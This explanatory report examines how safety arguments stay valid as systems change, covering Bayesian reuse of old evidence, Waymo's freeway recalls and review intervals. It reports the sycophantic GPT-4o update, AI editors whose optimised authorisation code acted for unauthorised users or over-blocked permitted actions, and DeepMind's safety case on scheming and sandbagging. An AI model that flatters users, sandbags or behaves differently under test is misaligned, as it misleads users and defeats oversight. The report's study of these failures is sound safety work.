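Researchers have mostly tested language models on tasks other than updating an assurance case after a change. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the tasks that existing methods cover: writing assurance cases, verifying them, putting them into formal notation, analysing their meaning, assessing them, and generating reasons to doubt them. The paper adds reviewing them. Updating them is not on the list, and there do not seem to be published error rates for it.

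Good results on the other tasks would be only indirect evidence that a model can trace the effects of a change. A model that writes a convincing new argument could write a convincing revision that leaves out an affected claim, and the fluent text might make the omission harder to notice.

A useful test would give a model old safety cases, descriptions of real changes, and the documents that engineers had at the time. Researchers would compare its suggestions with the effects that experts eventually found, and count missed effects separately from false alarms. The cases would have to be absent from the model's training data. Until somebody runs such a test, it is reasonable to use models to suggest extra things to check, but not to treat a model's failure to flag a claim as evidence that the claim is unaffected.

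### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All these methods work better when engineers write down what each claim depends on. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording a reason to doubt a claim. The form includes the affected claim, the underlying assumptions and the events that should prompt a review.

The main example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that using several sensors made detection more reliable. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. An engineer who knew about this could connect a change in calibration to the claim about detection, but nothing in the original argument showed the connection.

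Handwritten records can also contain mistakes. The drone's card labels the affected claim C3.2, but the text of the paper calls it G1.2. A person can easily see that both labels refer to the same claim, but software following the label could go to the wrong place or find nothing. Gohar and colleagues have tried the form on two case studies and leave user studies for later, so it is not yet clear how well busy engineers would fill it in.

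Learned components make unrecorded dependencies much more common. In ordinary software, a tool can list the functions that call a changed function. A neural network has no comparable list, because retraining can alter most of its parameters at once and no particular parameter corresponds to "intersections" or "shadows". When TaxiNet became worse overall after extra training on intersections, its developers could not have learned from any link in a document where to look for the new failures.

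No one could have recorded the network's trouble with shadows before tests revealed it. The same is probably true of many features that a network learns from its training images, and better record-keeping would not solve this.

Tracing is therefore much more reliable outside a learned component than inside it. After retraining, engineers should assume that every claim about the network's behaviour is affected, including claims about conditions that the retraining was not meant to change. Version records can help them separate other evidence that relied on the old network, such as the failover tests, from evidence that did not, such as the controller's simulated runs. For the taxiing aircraft, the engineers would not have to repeat the controller's tests, but they would still have to retest the network in every condition that the argument covers.

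## How much of the old evidence survives a change?

Once engineers have traced a change, they know which evidence came from the old version of the system, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose an airline's aircraft has taxied itself 100,000 times without a failure, and the airline then changes the system. The record no longer describes the aircraft in service, but it would be odd to treat the new version as if nobody had ever operated anything like it.

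Current practice tends to either discard the old evidence or count it in full. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so even a small change rules out the whole record. Other guidelines let developers argue that a changed system is "proven in use", but *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, 2024) points out that they don't specify how much weight the old evidence deserves. Adding new results to old counts, as in the Beta update for the failover, gives every old test full weight, which is right only if the change made no difference.

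### What a long record is worth

Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed a middle way called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an engineer starts with a full probability distribution for the system's failure rate and updates it with test results, but few engineers could justify beliefs that detailed. In the conservative version, the engineer states only a few defensible beliefs, and the calculation gives the least favourable answer among all the distributions that fit them.

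Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, were the first to use the method to combine evidence from an old system and its replacement. They assume that every use of a system has the same probability of failure, and that the outcome of one use does not affect the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that such assessments can do without the second assumption, so it may matter less than it seems.

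The clearest result comes from Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. It applies when engineers have good reason to think that a change is an improvement however safe the old version was. Adding an independent safety monitor is an example, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. The engineers state two beliefs:

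- With confidence θ, each version meets a demanding goal, a failure probability of at most ε.
- With confidence φ, the new version is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's failure probability.

The safety case requires a failure probability of at most *p*, which is less demanding than ε. Suppose the old version has an unlimited record without failures, and the new version has completed *n* operations without one. The lowest confidence that the new version meets the requirement is then:

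confidence = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Before the new version has operated, *n* is zero and the formula reduces to φ. Even if the old version had run forever without failing, the formula would therefore guarantee no more confidence in the new version than the engineers already have in the change.

Suppose the airline adds such a monitor to the taxiing aircraft. The safety case allows one failure in 1,000 operations, and the engineers are 80 percent confident that each version achieves one in 10,000. They are 95 percent confident that the monitor has not made the aircraft less safe, which leaves 5 percent for mistakes in its design or their analysis. Replacing φ with θ in the formula gives the confidence they would have without the old record.

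| Failure-free operations of the new version | Confidence without the old record | Confidence with an unlimited old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 500 | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| 1,730 | 95% | 98.9% |
| 3,560 | 99% | 99.8% |

The old record raises the starting odds from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. Each failure-free operation of the new version multiplies the odds by only about 1.0009, so it would take about 1,730 of them to raise the odds as much. The old record can't add more than that in this example, whether it contains a million operations or a billion. It adds the most confidence while the new version has little operating history of its own. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reports the same pattern.

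The value of the old record depends heavily on φ. When φ is 90 percent, the record is worth about 900 operations. When φ is 80 percent, it is worth nothing, because the engineers are no more confident in the improvement than they already were in the new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often comparable improvements have done harm. Adding safety channels seldom does harm. The case for retraining is much weaker, since extra training once made TaxiNet worse overall. Engineers who retrain a network would need a special reason to claim 95 percent confidence that they had not made it worse. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this kind of confidence.

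The method's conservatism also depends on the beliefs that engineers put into it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this conservatism as relative, not absolute. If engineers overestimate φ, the result will be too optimistic.

### Reasonable beliefs that mislead

Engineers often have a weaker reason to expect an improvement. They may know that systems built with newer methods are usually safer, but not that this one is safer than its predecessor, and that difference changes the result.

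Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The requirement is at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles. The company is 90 percent confident that the car achieves one in 10 billion in each city, and in one version of the example it is 95 percent confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Their formula gives the following confidence before the car has driven a mile in the second city:

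- about 94 percent after 460 million miles without a fatal accident in the first city
- about 86 percent after 10 billion
- about 10 percent after 50 billion

More miles without a fatal accident eventually lower the confidence because the remaining 5 percent of doubt could lie in the worst case that fits the company's beliefs, where the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Billions of such miles are strong evidence that the car is almost perfect in the first city, so they also make this worst case more likely. The stronger belief prevents this because it limits the doubt to 5 percent however safe the car turns out to be in the first city.

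No company is likely to collect 50 billion such miles. Two beliefs that look alike in a written safety argument can support very different claims, which is a danger in practice. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever form gives the better result.

The most recent worked example also uses the weaker belief. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car as winter turns to summer, which reduces the share of adverse driving situations from 14 to 9 percent. The paper calculates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The formula from Salako and colleagues gives about 160 for the same inputs, and another pair of figures in the 2026 paper implies about 550. The exact number is uncertain, but on all three figures a winter scenario counts for much less than a summer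 one. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's estimated failure rate as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly at least as good. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free uses of the new system, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the conservative answer is 2.6 in 100,000. The estimates differ because an improvement may turn a very bad system, which testing would expose quickly, into a mediocre one that can pass many tests before it fails.

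Failure-free operation can also mislead if the new conditions differ in a way that nobody considered. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. All these calculations also deal with a single change. The researchers have not yet worked out how experience should carry over through a series of changes, some of which aim to improve performance rather than safety.

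### Programs that had passed every test

A change can also alter what counts as safe, and then having passed an earlier test may no longer be evidence of safety. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by asking AI models to improve small programs over many generations. The programs decide whether an action is authorised, for example whether a user still has permission to open a file. Each history began with a correct program, and an AI editor that itself stayed the same tried to make the program cheaper to run or easier to maintain.

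One typical optimisation shows how a good program became unsafe. The original program checked the user's permission before every protected action. The editor saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The optimised program was correct under the initial rules and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which somebody further up the chain could withdraw without changing the token's version number. The optimised program kept acting for users who had lost their permission. The original program was still correct because it checked every time.

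In the first study, three AI models produced 72 histories, and the new dependency arrived after four generations. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 then became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block actions they should have allowed, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. Every editor received the new rules and tests at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues then varied which programs had to pass the current tests. They distinguished the program that runs from the one the editor revises next. The table gives the number of unsafe programs in the 72 histories six generations after the change. The independent tests combined events in ways that the main tests did not.

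| Which program must pass the current tests | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on the independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one the editor revises | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one that runs | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the editor's starting point made no difference to safety, because the system still chose what to run by its old scores.

A second study used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two existing tools for evolving programs that keep an archive of earlier programs and their scores. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by historical scores kept an unsafe program in use, even though the archive contained a correct one. All 22 unsafe programs were still in use after 100 rounds of editing. The optimised programs had earned high scores under the old rules, and nobody had marked those scores as out of date.

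The researchers also continued the same searches from round 20 to round 60, with and without rescoring the archive under the current tests. Rescoring reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to zero on the main ("original") suite and from 25 to 3 on the independent tests. All 48 programs chosen after rescoring were fully correct on the main suite, meaning that they were safe and completed all the permitted work, compared with 7 of the 48 chosen by historical scores. In at least one recorded case, the system replaced the unsafe program with a correct one from the archive before the editor had written any new code.

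The old tests remained largely useful in this experiment because a developer can rerun them after a change, and add new cases, to learn about the current system. Their earlier results lost most of their value. A stored pass is still an accurate record of what happened under the old rules, but it doesn't show whether the program is safe under the new ones. The three remaining failures show that even fresh results cover only what the tests include.

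### Why rejecting bad updates was not enough

Unsafe programs also stayed in use for a reason unrelated to old scores. In each generation, the system tested the current program and two proposed replacements. If all three failed, a common rule was to reject the replacements and keep the current program, so the system went on running a program it had found to be unsafe.

To isolate the effect of this rule, Zhang and colleagues started from 42 programs that had already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each program. The current program and both repairs failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe. With the same proposals and test results, switching back to the original correct program made all 14 safe.

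An authority that rejects an update to an aircraft can make the same mistake. If it rejects a retrained taxiing network, the airline may not install that network, but someone still has to decide whether the aircraft can keep taxiing itself with the old one.

Going back to an older version helps only if that version passes the current tests. Some programs that had passed the old suite failed after the rules changed, so choosing the most recently approved one would not always have worked. In a separate test, a rule change made every archived program unsafe, and the system had to pause until the editor produced one that passed.

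The starting point also affected repairs. Three other AI editors had produced the 42 failed programs. When they revised the failed versions, 14 programs were still unsafe after six generations, compared with one when they restarted from the original correct program. The advantage of restarting varied between editors, and GPT and Sonnet left far fewer failures. Optimisation was still beneficial with these safeguards. In the main study, programs that had to pass full testing every time finished fully correct and cost on average at least 43 percent less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of the tests.

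The researchers compared these selection rules on the same programs, so the experiment is good evidence about how the rules work but poor evidence about how often real systems fail. All 22 persistent failures in the archive study came from one AI model, although Sonnet had the same problem in a further test with Casbin, a real tool for managing permissions. The tasks were small, each history began with a program known to be correct, and the researchers supplied new rules and tests as soon as the dependency appeared.

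Few of those advantages exist outside a software testbed. Nobody would tell an airline that the runway markings had begun to wear off, or give it suitable tests. Rerunning thousands of taxi operations also takes far longer than rerunning a test suite, and TaxiNet never had a fully correct original version to go back to.

### The GPT-4o update

One example from a deployed system is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

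OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes:

- **Automated evaluations** covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model before release. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing.
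- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

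The user trial was especially weak evidence on this point. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial that measures whether users like the model will tend to have the same bias. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. If so, neither tests of each change alone nor evidence about the previous version could have justified the combined update.

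OpenAI withdrew the model fairly quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had an earlier version that behaved better, just as the experimenters still had their original programs.

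This is OpenAI's own account. The company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and does not estimate how many people the update harmed. The account is still credible on the main point, because OpenAI admits that it overruled a correct warning. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

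### Comparing each version with the last

OpenAI's user trial compared versions, and developers who frequently update a system will probably rely on such comparisons more and more, because they take less work than a new safety argument. If the first version was acceptably safe and each later one is no worse than the one before, the latest version should be acceptably safe too.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from January 2026, includes a reusable pattern called continuous evolution for managing updates and redeployment. The paper explains that developers often have no agreed right answers to test an AI system against, so they argue that it is "no worse than baseline". But the baseline may be a human process or an automated system that nobody formally certified. In that case, the comparison can show that the new system is as safe as the old one, but not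 that either is safe enough.

When the baseline is sound, a developer can compare the new version with it by running both on the same cases and examining the ones where they differ. Rerunning the baseline is better than relying on its old scores because both versions are then tested under current conditions.

The reasoning weakens as the chain gets longer, because in practice "no worse" usually means "not much worse". Suppose every update may raise the failure rate by up to 5 percent of its current value. Fifteen updates could then double the failure rate, and a year of weekly updates could multiply it by more than twelve, even though every update passed its comparison. The same problem arises if each version of the intensive-care software may lose two points of sensitivity, but frequent updates make the losses accumulate much faster.

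Losses can also build up because tests fail to detect them. If the old version fails in 1 percent of runs and the new one in 1.5 percent, a comparison of 1,000 runs of each would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A developer who releases every update unless a test proves it worse would release about three in four updates that raise the failure rate by half in this way. It is much safer to require evidence that the new version's failure rate is within a set margin of the old one's, because a small or careless test then counts against the update.

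Doubt accumulates in a similar way. If engineers are 95 percent confident that each of ten updates was harmless, and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 60 percent confident that all ten were. If the doubts are not independent, the figure could be as low as 50 percent. A later improvement may make up for an earlier loss, but engineers should not count on this unless they have measured the improvement.

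The best remedy is to compare each update with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA asks, and to limit the total loss of performance. For example, an airline could let the taxiing aircraft's failure rate rise by at most 10 percent above the approved level across all updates. An update that used half of this allowance would leave only half for later ones. The airline would need a separate limit for each important kind of failure, because a network that got better on cloudy days and worse at intersections could keep the same average.

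The airline still needs an absolute standard when it compares each new network with the same original. If worn markings make the approved network unsafe, a new network that performs equally badly would still pass the comparison. The airline therefore has to test both versions under current conditions and check the new one against the target level of safety.

Some developers cannot make the comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. By the time the application's owner notices a difference, the old model may no longer be available. To prepare for this, the owner can save the old model's answers to a fixed set of test questions and regularly ask the current model the same questions.

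## Can human review keep pace with change?

A developer that reruns its tests on every new version still needs someone to judge whether the results support the safety argument. The developer may change the system again while the reviewers work, so human review keeps pace only if they finish before the next change that needs review.

### A three-month review and a fortnightly release

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

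Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They read the case separately, worked out how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They spent some of that time reconstructing information DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system and its surroundings. They produced one round of comments, whereas in a full review the developer would reply and the reviewers would respond.

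The review appeared in April 2026, about ten months after Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had released newer models by then. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a period only about two weeks longer than the review took. The pace then increased. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported at the time that the company was still speeding up its releases.

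At that rate, Google would release about six more models during a three-month review. The same six people working full time could finish in about three weeks, which is still longer than the average gap between releases. Google could afford more reviewers, since four such reviews in seven weeks would occupy only about ten people full time. But extra teams would not make any single review faster, so each team would still finish after the next model was out, unless Google delayed that model.

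Not every release needs a full review. Neon scores 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to a Google slide that the software developer Willison describes, and Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, scores 60. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the company brings in independent testers for models with new capabilities or significantly better performance, which implies that other models can go without independent testing. This is a reasonable way to use scarce reviewers, but a general index is a poor guide to whether a safety argument still holds, because a model could gain one point overall and become much better at recognising tests.

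### Reviewing the argument once and the results often

Most of the faults Barrett and colleagues found were in the argument and were not specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. It did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. It also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

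If DeepMind corrected these faults, the corrections would carry over to later models. A slow, thorough review of the argument could therefore cover many releases, and reviewers would only have to check the new test results for each one. This is the most promising way for human review to keep up, because definitions and reasoning need to change much less often than models do.

Human review works only while the new model leaves the safety argument's reasoning intact. DeepMind's tests can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model is not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Barrett and colleagues found no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and the assumption becomes harder to defend as models improve. They also point out that some of the abilities underlying stealth and situational awareness make a product more useful, so the developer is working to create conditions that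 would defeat its own safety argument.

They conclude that the safety case should list the observed behaviours that would make it invalid. For the scheming case, the list might include the model passing one of the stealth tests, or mentioning in its reasoning that a task looks like a test. A reviewer could check a new model against such a list in days. The list would not cover surprises, but without one, the reviewer has to work out what matters from scratch each time.

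Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, the slow review delayed nothing and the comparison with release dates is somewhat unfair to DeepMind. DeepMind would also have relied on other, unpublished reasoning to support the release.

### How Waymo approves its software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, already separates the argument from the results in this way. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version is ready. They include predicted collisions compared with those of human drivers, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cybersecurity.

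Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the version under review. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, so it is harder to adjust them to fit the results.

An approval covers one configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a particular use. The Board can also limit how many miles the fleet may drive with the new version, divide those miles between cities, and require a gradual rollout. These limits let the company approve a version it still has some doubt about without exposing the whole fleet to the consequences.

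In its safety case, Waymo argues that the approval process, properly followed, will keep the risk of each release acceptable. The company therefore does not need a new safety case for every version, which makes frequent releases manageable. But the argument depends on the quality of the process. If its twelve criteria miss a hazard, they will probably miss it in every release until there is an incident on the road.

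The three tiers also consist entirely of Waymo's own staff. The company had a separate team write the safety case, partly to reduce confirmation bias, and another internal reviewer check it. That is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but they all still work for a company that wants to expand.

### Review intervals in older industries

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require Britain's offshore oil and gas operators to thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. For a material change, operators must also send the revised case to the authority at least three months beforehand, and the revision has no effect until the authority accepts it.

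*Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the industry's trade body, OEUK, quotes the official explanation that a material change is likely to alter the basis on which the authority accepted the case. This can be hard to judge, according to the guidance, which rates its examples on a five-point scale from "Yes" to "No". In *Material change to a safety case*, written for earlier regulations, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says it may challenge an operator's judgement.

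A material change does not restart the five-year period between reviews. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the authority assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. Without the periodic review, an operator could have twenty revisions accepted without anyone reading the whole case after its first approval. The authority can also order a review at any time, for instance if it suspects that the case no longer describes the installation.

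Nuclear plants have longer intervals between reviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a comprehensive review that typically takes place every ten years. The agency considers this interval appropriate because safety standards and operating practices are likely to change in that time. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, considers the safety case revalidated by a successful review until the next one.

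These intervals suit equipment that changes slowly. If an offshore operator makes one material change a year, the three-month notice takes up a quarter of the time between changes. For Google's autumn releases, the same notice would have been about six times as long as the gap between releases. AI developers could copy the structure of the offshore rules, but the periods would have to be much shorter.

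### The rules for AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has a similar structure. For each of its most advanced models, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail. This is very close to what Barrett and colleagues thought was missing from DeepMind's published case.

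The developer must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the cause is a change the developer made, the developer must finish the update before that change reaches the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

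The companies' own rules differ in what prompts a new assessment:

- **Google DeepMind** tests its models at regular intervals against "alert thresholds", which it sets below the levels of capability that concern it. Barrett and colleagues explain, citing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, that if a model does not reach an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the more serious level above it.
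- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, if they mean that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.
- **Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 promises a report on risk every three to six months.

DeepMind's assumption was safer when models came out less often. If the regular tests were three months apart and a new model came out every two weeks, one set of results would have to cover about six models. The thresholds include a margin for progress between tests, but someone has to check that the margin is large enough for the current rate of progress.

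External reviews of Anthropic's reports have been somewhat faster than the review of DeepMind's safety case. METR, an independent evaluator, published reviews in October 2025 and March 2026. The second, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, came about five weeks after the model's release. Barrett and colleagues worked part-time and had much less contact with DeepMind, so METR's better access probably explains some of the difference. Five weeks is still long enough for a problem to affect many users before the reviewers report it.

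### When a service never stops

The safety argument for the taxiing aircraft can be revised between missions because nobody relies on the aircraft while it is parked. An online chatbot has no such break, and neither does a robotaxi fleet. Individual cars park, but others keep driving, and the safety argument is about software that all the cars share.

A mission could instead mean the service life of one version, from when the developer deploys it to when the developer withdraws it. People would review the safety argument for the next version while the current one is still in use. This keeps the main benefit of revising offline: people can examine a fixed version before anyone depends on it.

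The definition is much less helpful when the system's surroundings change. If a city introduces a new kind of road sign, the safety argument for the version in service is immediately out of date, but its "mission" may have weeks left, so some other event has to prompt a review.

Several versions may also be in service at the same time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the US road safety regulator, describes a Waymo update that changed how the company's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, so for up to twelve days some cars had it and others did not. Each version needed its own safety argument, because a claim that relied on the update was true of only part of the fleet.

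Safety performance indicators have to be tracked separately for each version too. Suppose a tenth of a fleet runs a new version that fails three times as often as the old one. The failure rate for the whole fleet rises by only 20 percent, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Counting failures by version would show the threefold difference, although it would take longer to collect enough data on the smaller group.

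### Choosing when to review

A release is the easiest boundary to enforce because the developer controls it and can refuse to proceed without a review. Its weakness is that it depends on how a release is defined. According to Future Transport-News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*, Waymo applies its readiness process before entering new areas, adopting new vehicle platforms or making major software upgrades. Somebody has to decide which upgrades are major, and a developer under pressure could call an update minor or split a large one into several small ones.

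Reviews on fixed dates are the best protection against gradual drift because they don't depend on anyone noticing or admitting a change, but they have to be frequent enough. Google went from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 in less than a year and a half, so the five-year interval used offshore would be pointless for an AI model. Six months is more sensible, although a developer releasing a model every two weeks could release a dozen in that time.

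Capability thresholds direct reviewers to the models most likely to be dangerous. They are less useful for catching faults that have little to do with capability. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would probably not have crossed such a threshold, because flattering users does not require a more capable model.

Incidents prompt a review only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when a car drives slowly into an empty construction zone, but not when the harm must never happen. An indicator crossing its limit usually gives earlier warning, if engineers chose the right thing to measure and set a limit that random variation won't repeatedly breach.

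Each boundary misses changes that another would catch, so the best rule is to review the argument as soon as any of them is reached. Reviews can vary in depth. A breached indicator might lead engineers to re-examine one claim, while the fixed date would require someone to read the whole argument. Offshore operators already work roughly this way.

### Waymo's freeway pauses

Whatever the trigger, revising a safety argument takes time after a fault is found. The usual response is to restrict or stop operation until the revision is finished. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 is an example.

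The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describe the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. |
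| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until the company improves how it identifies and responds to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes. |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles. Freeway driving resumes from 25 June. |
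| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more follow. |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stops driverless freeway rides in other states too. |

In May, the company restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents but took another five weeks to produce a fix and resume. If it had waited for the fix, its cars would have spent those weeks on freeways with a known fault. The committee could act without knowing the cause because the cars had repeatedly done something that, according to the safety argument, they would avoid.

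The restriction was also narrow: Waymo kept driving on city streets, where the claims about freeways did not apply. A company can limit a pause like this only if its safety argument shows which claims depend on the one in doubt. City streets also have construction zones, so Waymo would have needed some reason to think its cars handled those better, or that lower speeds made mistakes less serious.

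Waymo did something similar after one of its cars drove into floodwater on 20 April. The company restricted driving that day where flooding on faster roads was more likely, and decided on a recall four days later (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) treated tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

Waymo's June software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made operational changes so that remote staff could help more. The fix did not last, and there were at least eleven further incidents from October onwards.

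The fix may have been incomplete, or the cars may have met more closures or different kinds. The number of failures alone is not enough to tell which. Eleven failures in 500 closures would be alarming, while eleven in 50,000 might mean the June software was a great improvement. Waymo should know roughly how many closures its cars handled correctly, and a regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving again should ask for that number.

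Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that they caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV found an imminent hazard. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's view that incursions had kept recurring despite corrective action. The DMV's description fits the sequence better, since the same kind of failure returned after a recall meant to correct it. Waymo may still be right that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, but a good average record is compatible with a false claim about construction zones, where workers are exposed to this specific fault.

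By the end of November, Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed-lane problem and still had no permanent fix. The remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which is a good way to gather evidence because safety during the tests does not depend on the claim being tested. The DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and has given no timetable.

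### Who may stop a system and who may restart it

Stopping a system and restarting it need different rules, because a mistaken stop usually wastes money and causes inconvenience, while a mistaken restart can injure people. It makes sense to let a small group stop a system quickly on limited evidence, and to require a stronger case from more senior or more independent people before it restarts.

Waymo's procedures partly follow this pattern. Its Field Safety programme can suspend some or all of the service, and its Safety Board approves releases. In June, though, the company wrote the fix and also decided it was good enough to resume service. In November, the DMV took over that decision in California by changing Waymo's permit.

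The November dates are a good argument for giving an outside authority that power. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents. In November, three cars entered a closure on the 5th, another tried to pass police cars on the 6th, and three more incidents followed on the 9th. On the 11th, the DMV ended driverless freeway rides in California. Waymo may have been preparing to act, and Paoletto mentions earlier restrictions, but those restrictions had not been enough.

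Outside authorities have limits too. The DMV's order applied only within its state, and Waymo itself chose to pause elsewhere. Responsibility can also be split within a state. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows that the company needs approval from California's utilities regulator for its passenger safety plan, and that it asked for this approval in January when it expanded the conditions in which it operates. An operator that revises one safety argument may therefore have to satisfy several authorities that work at different speeds.

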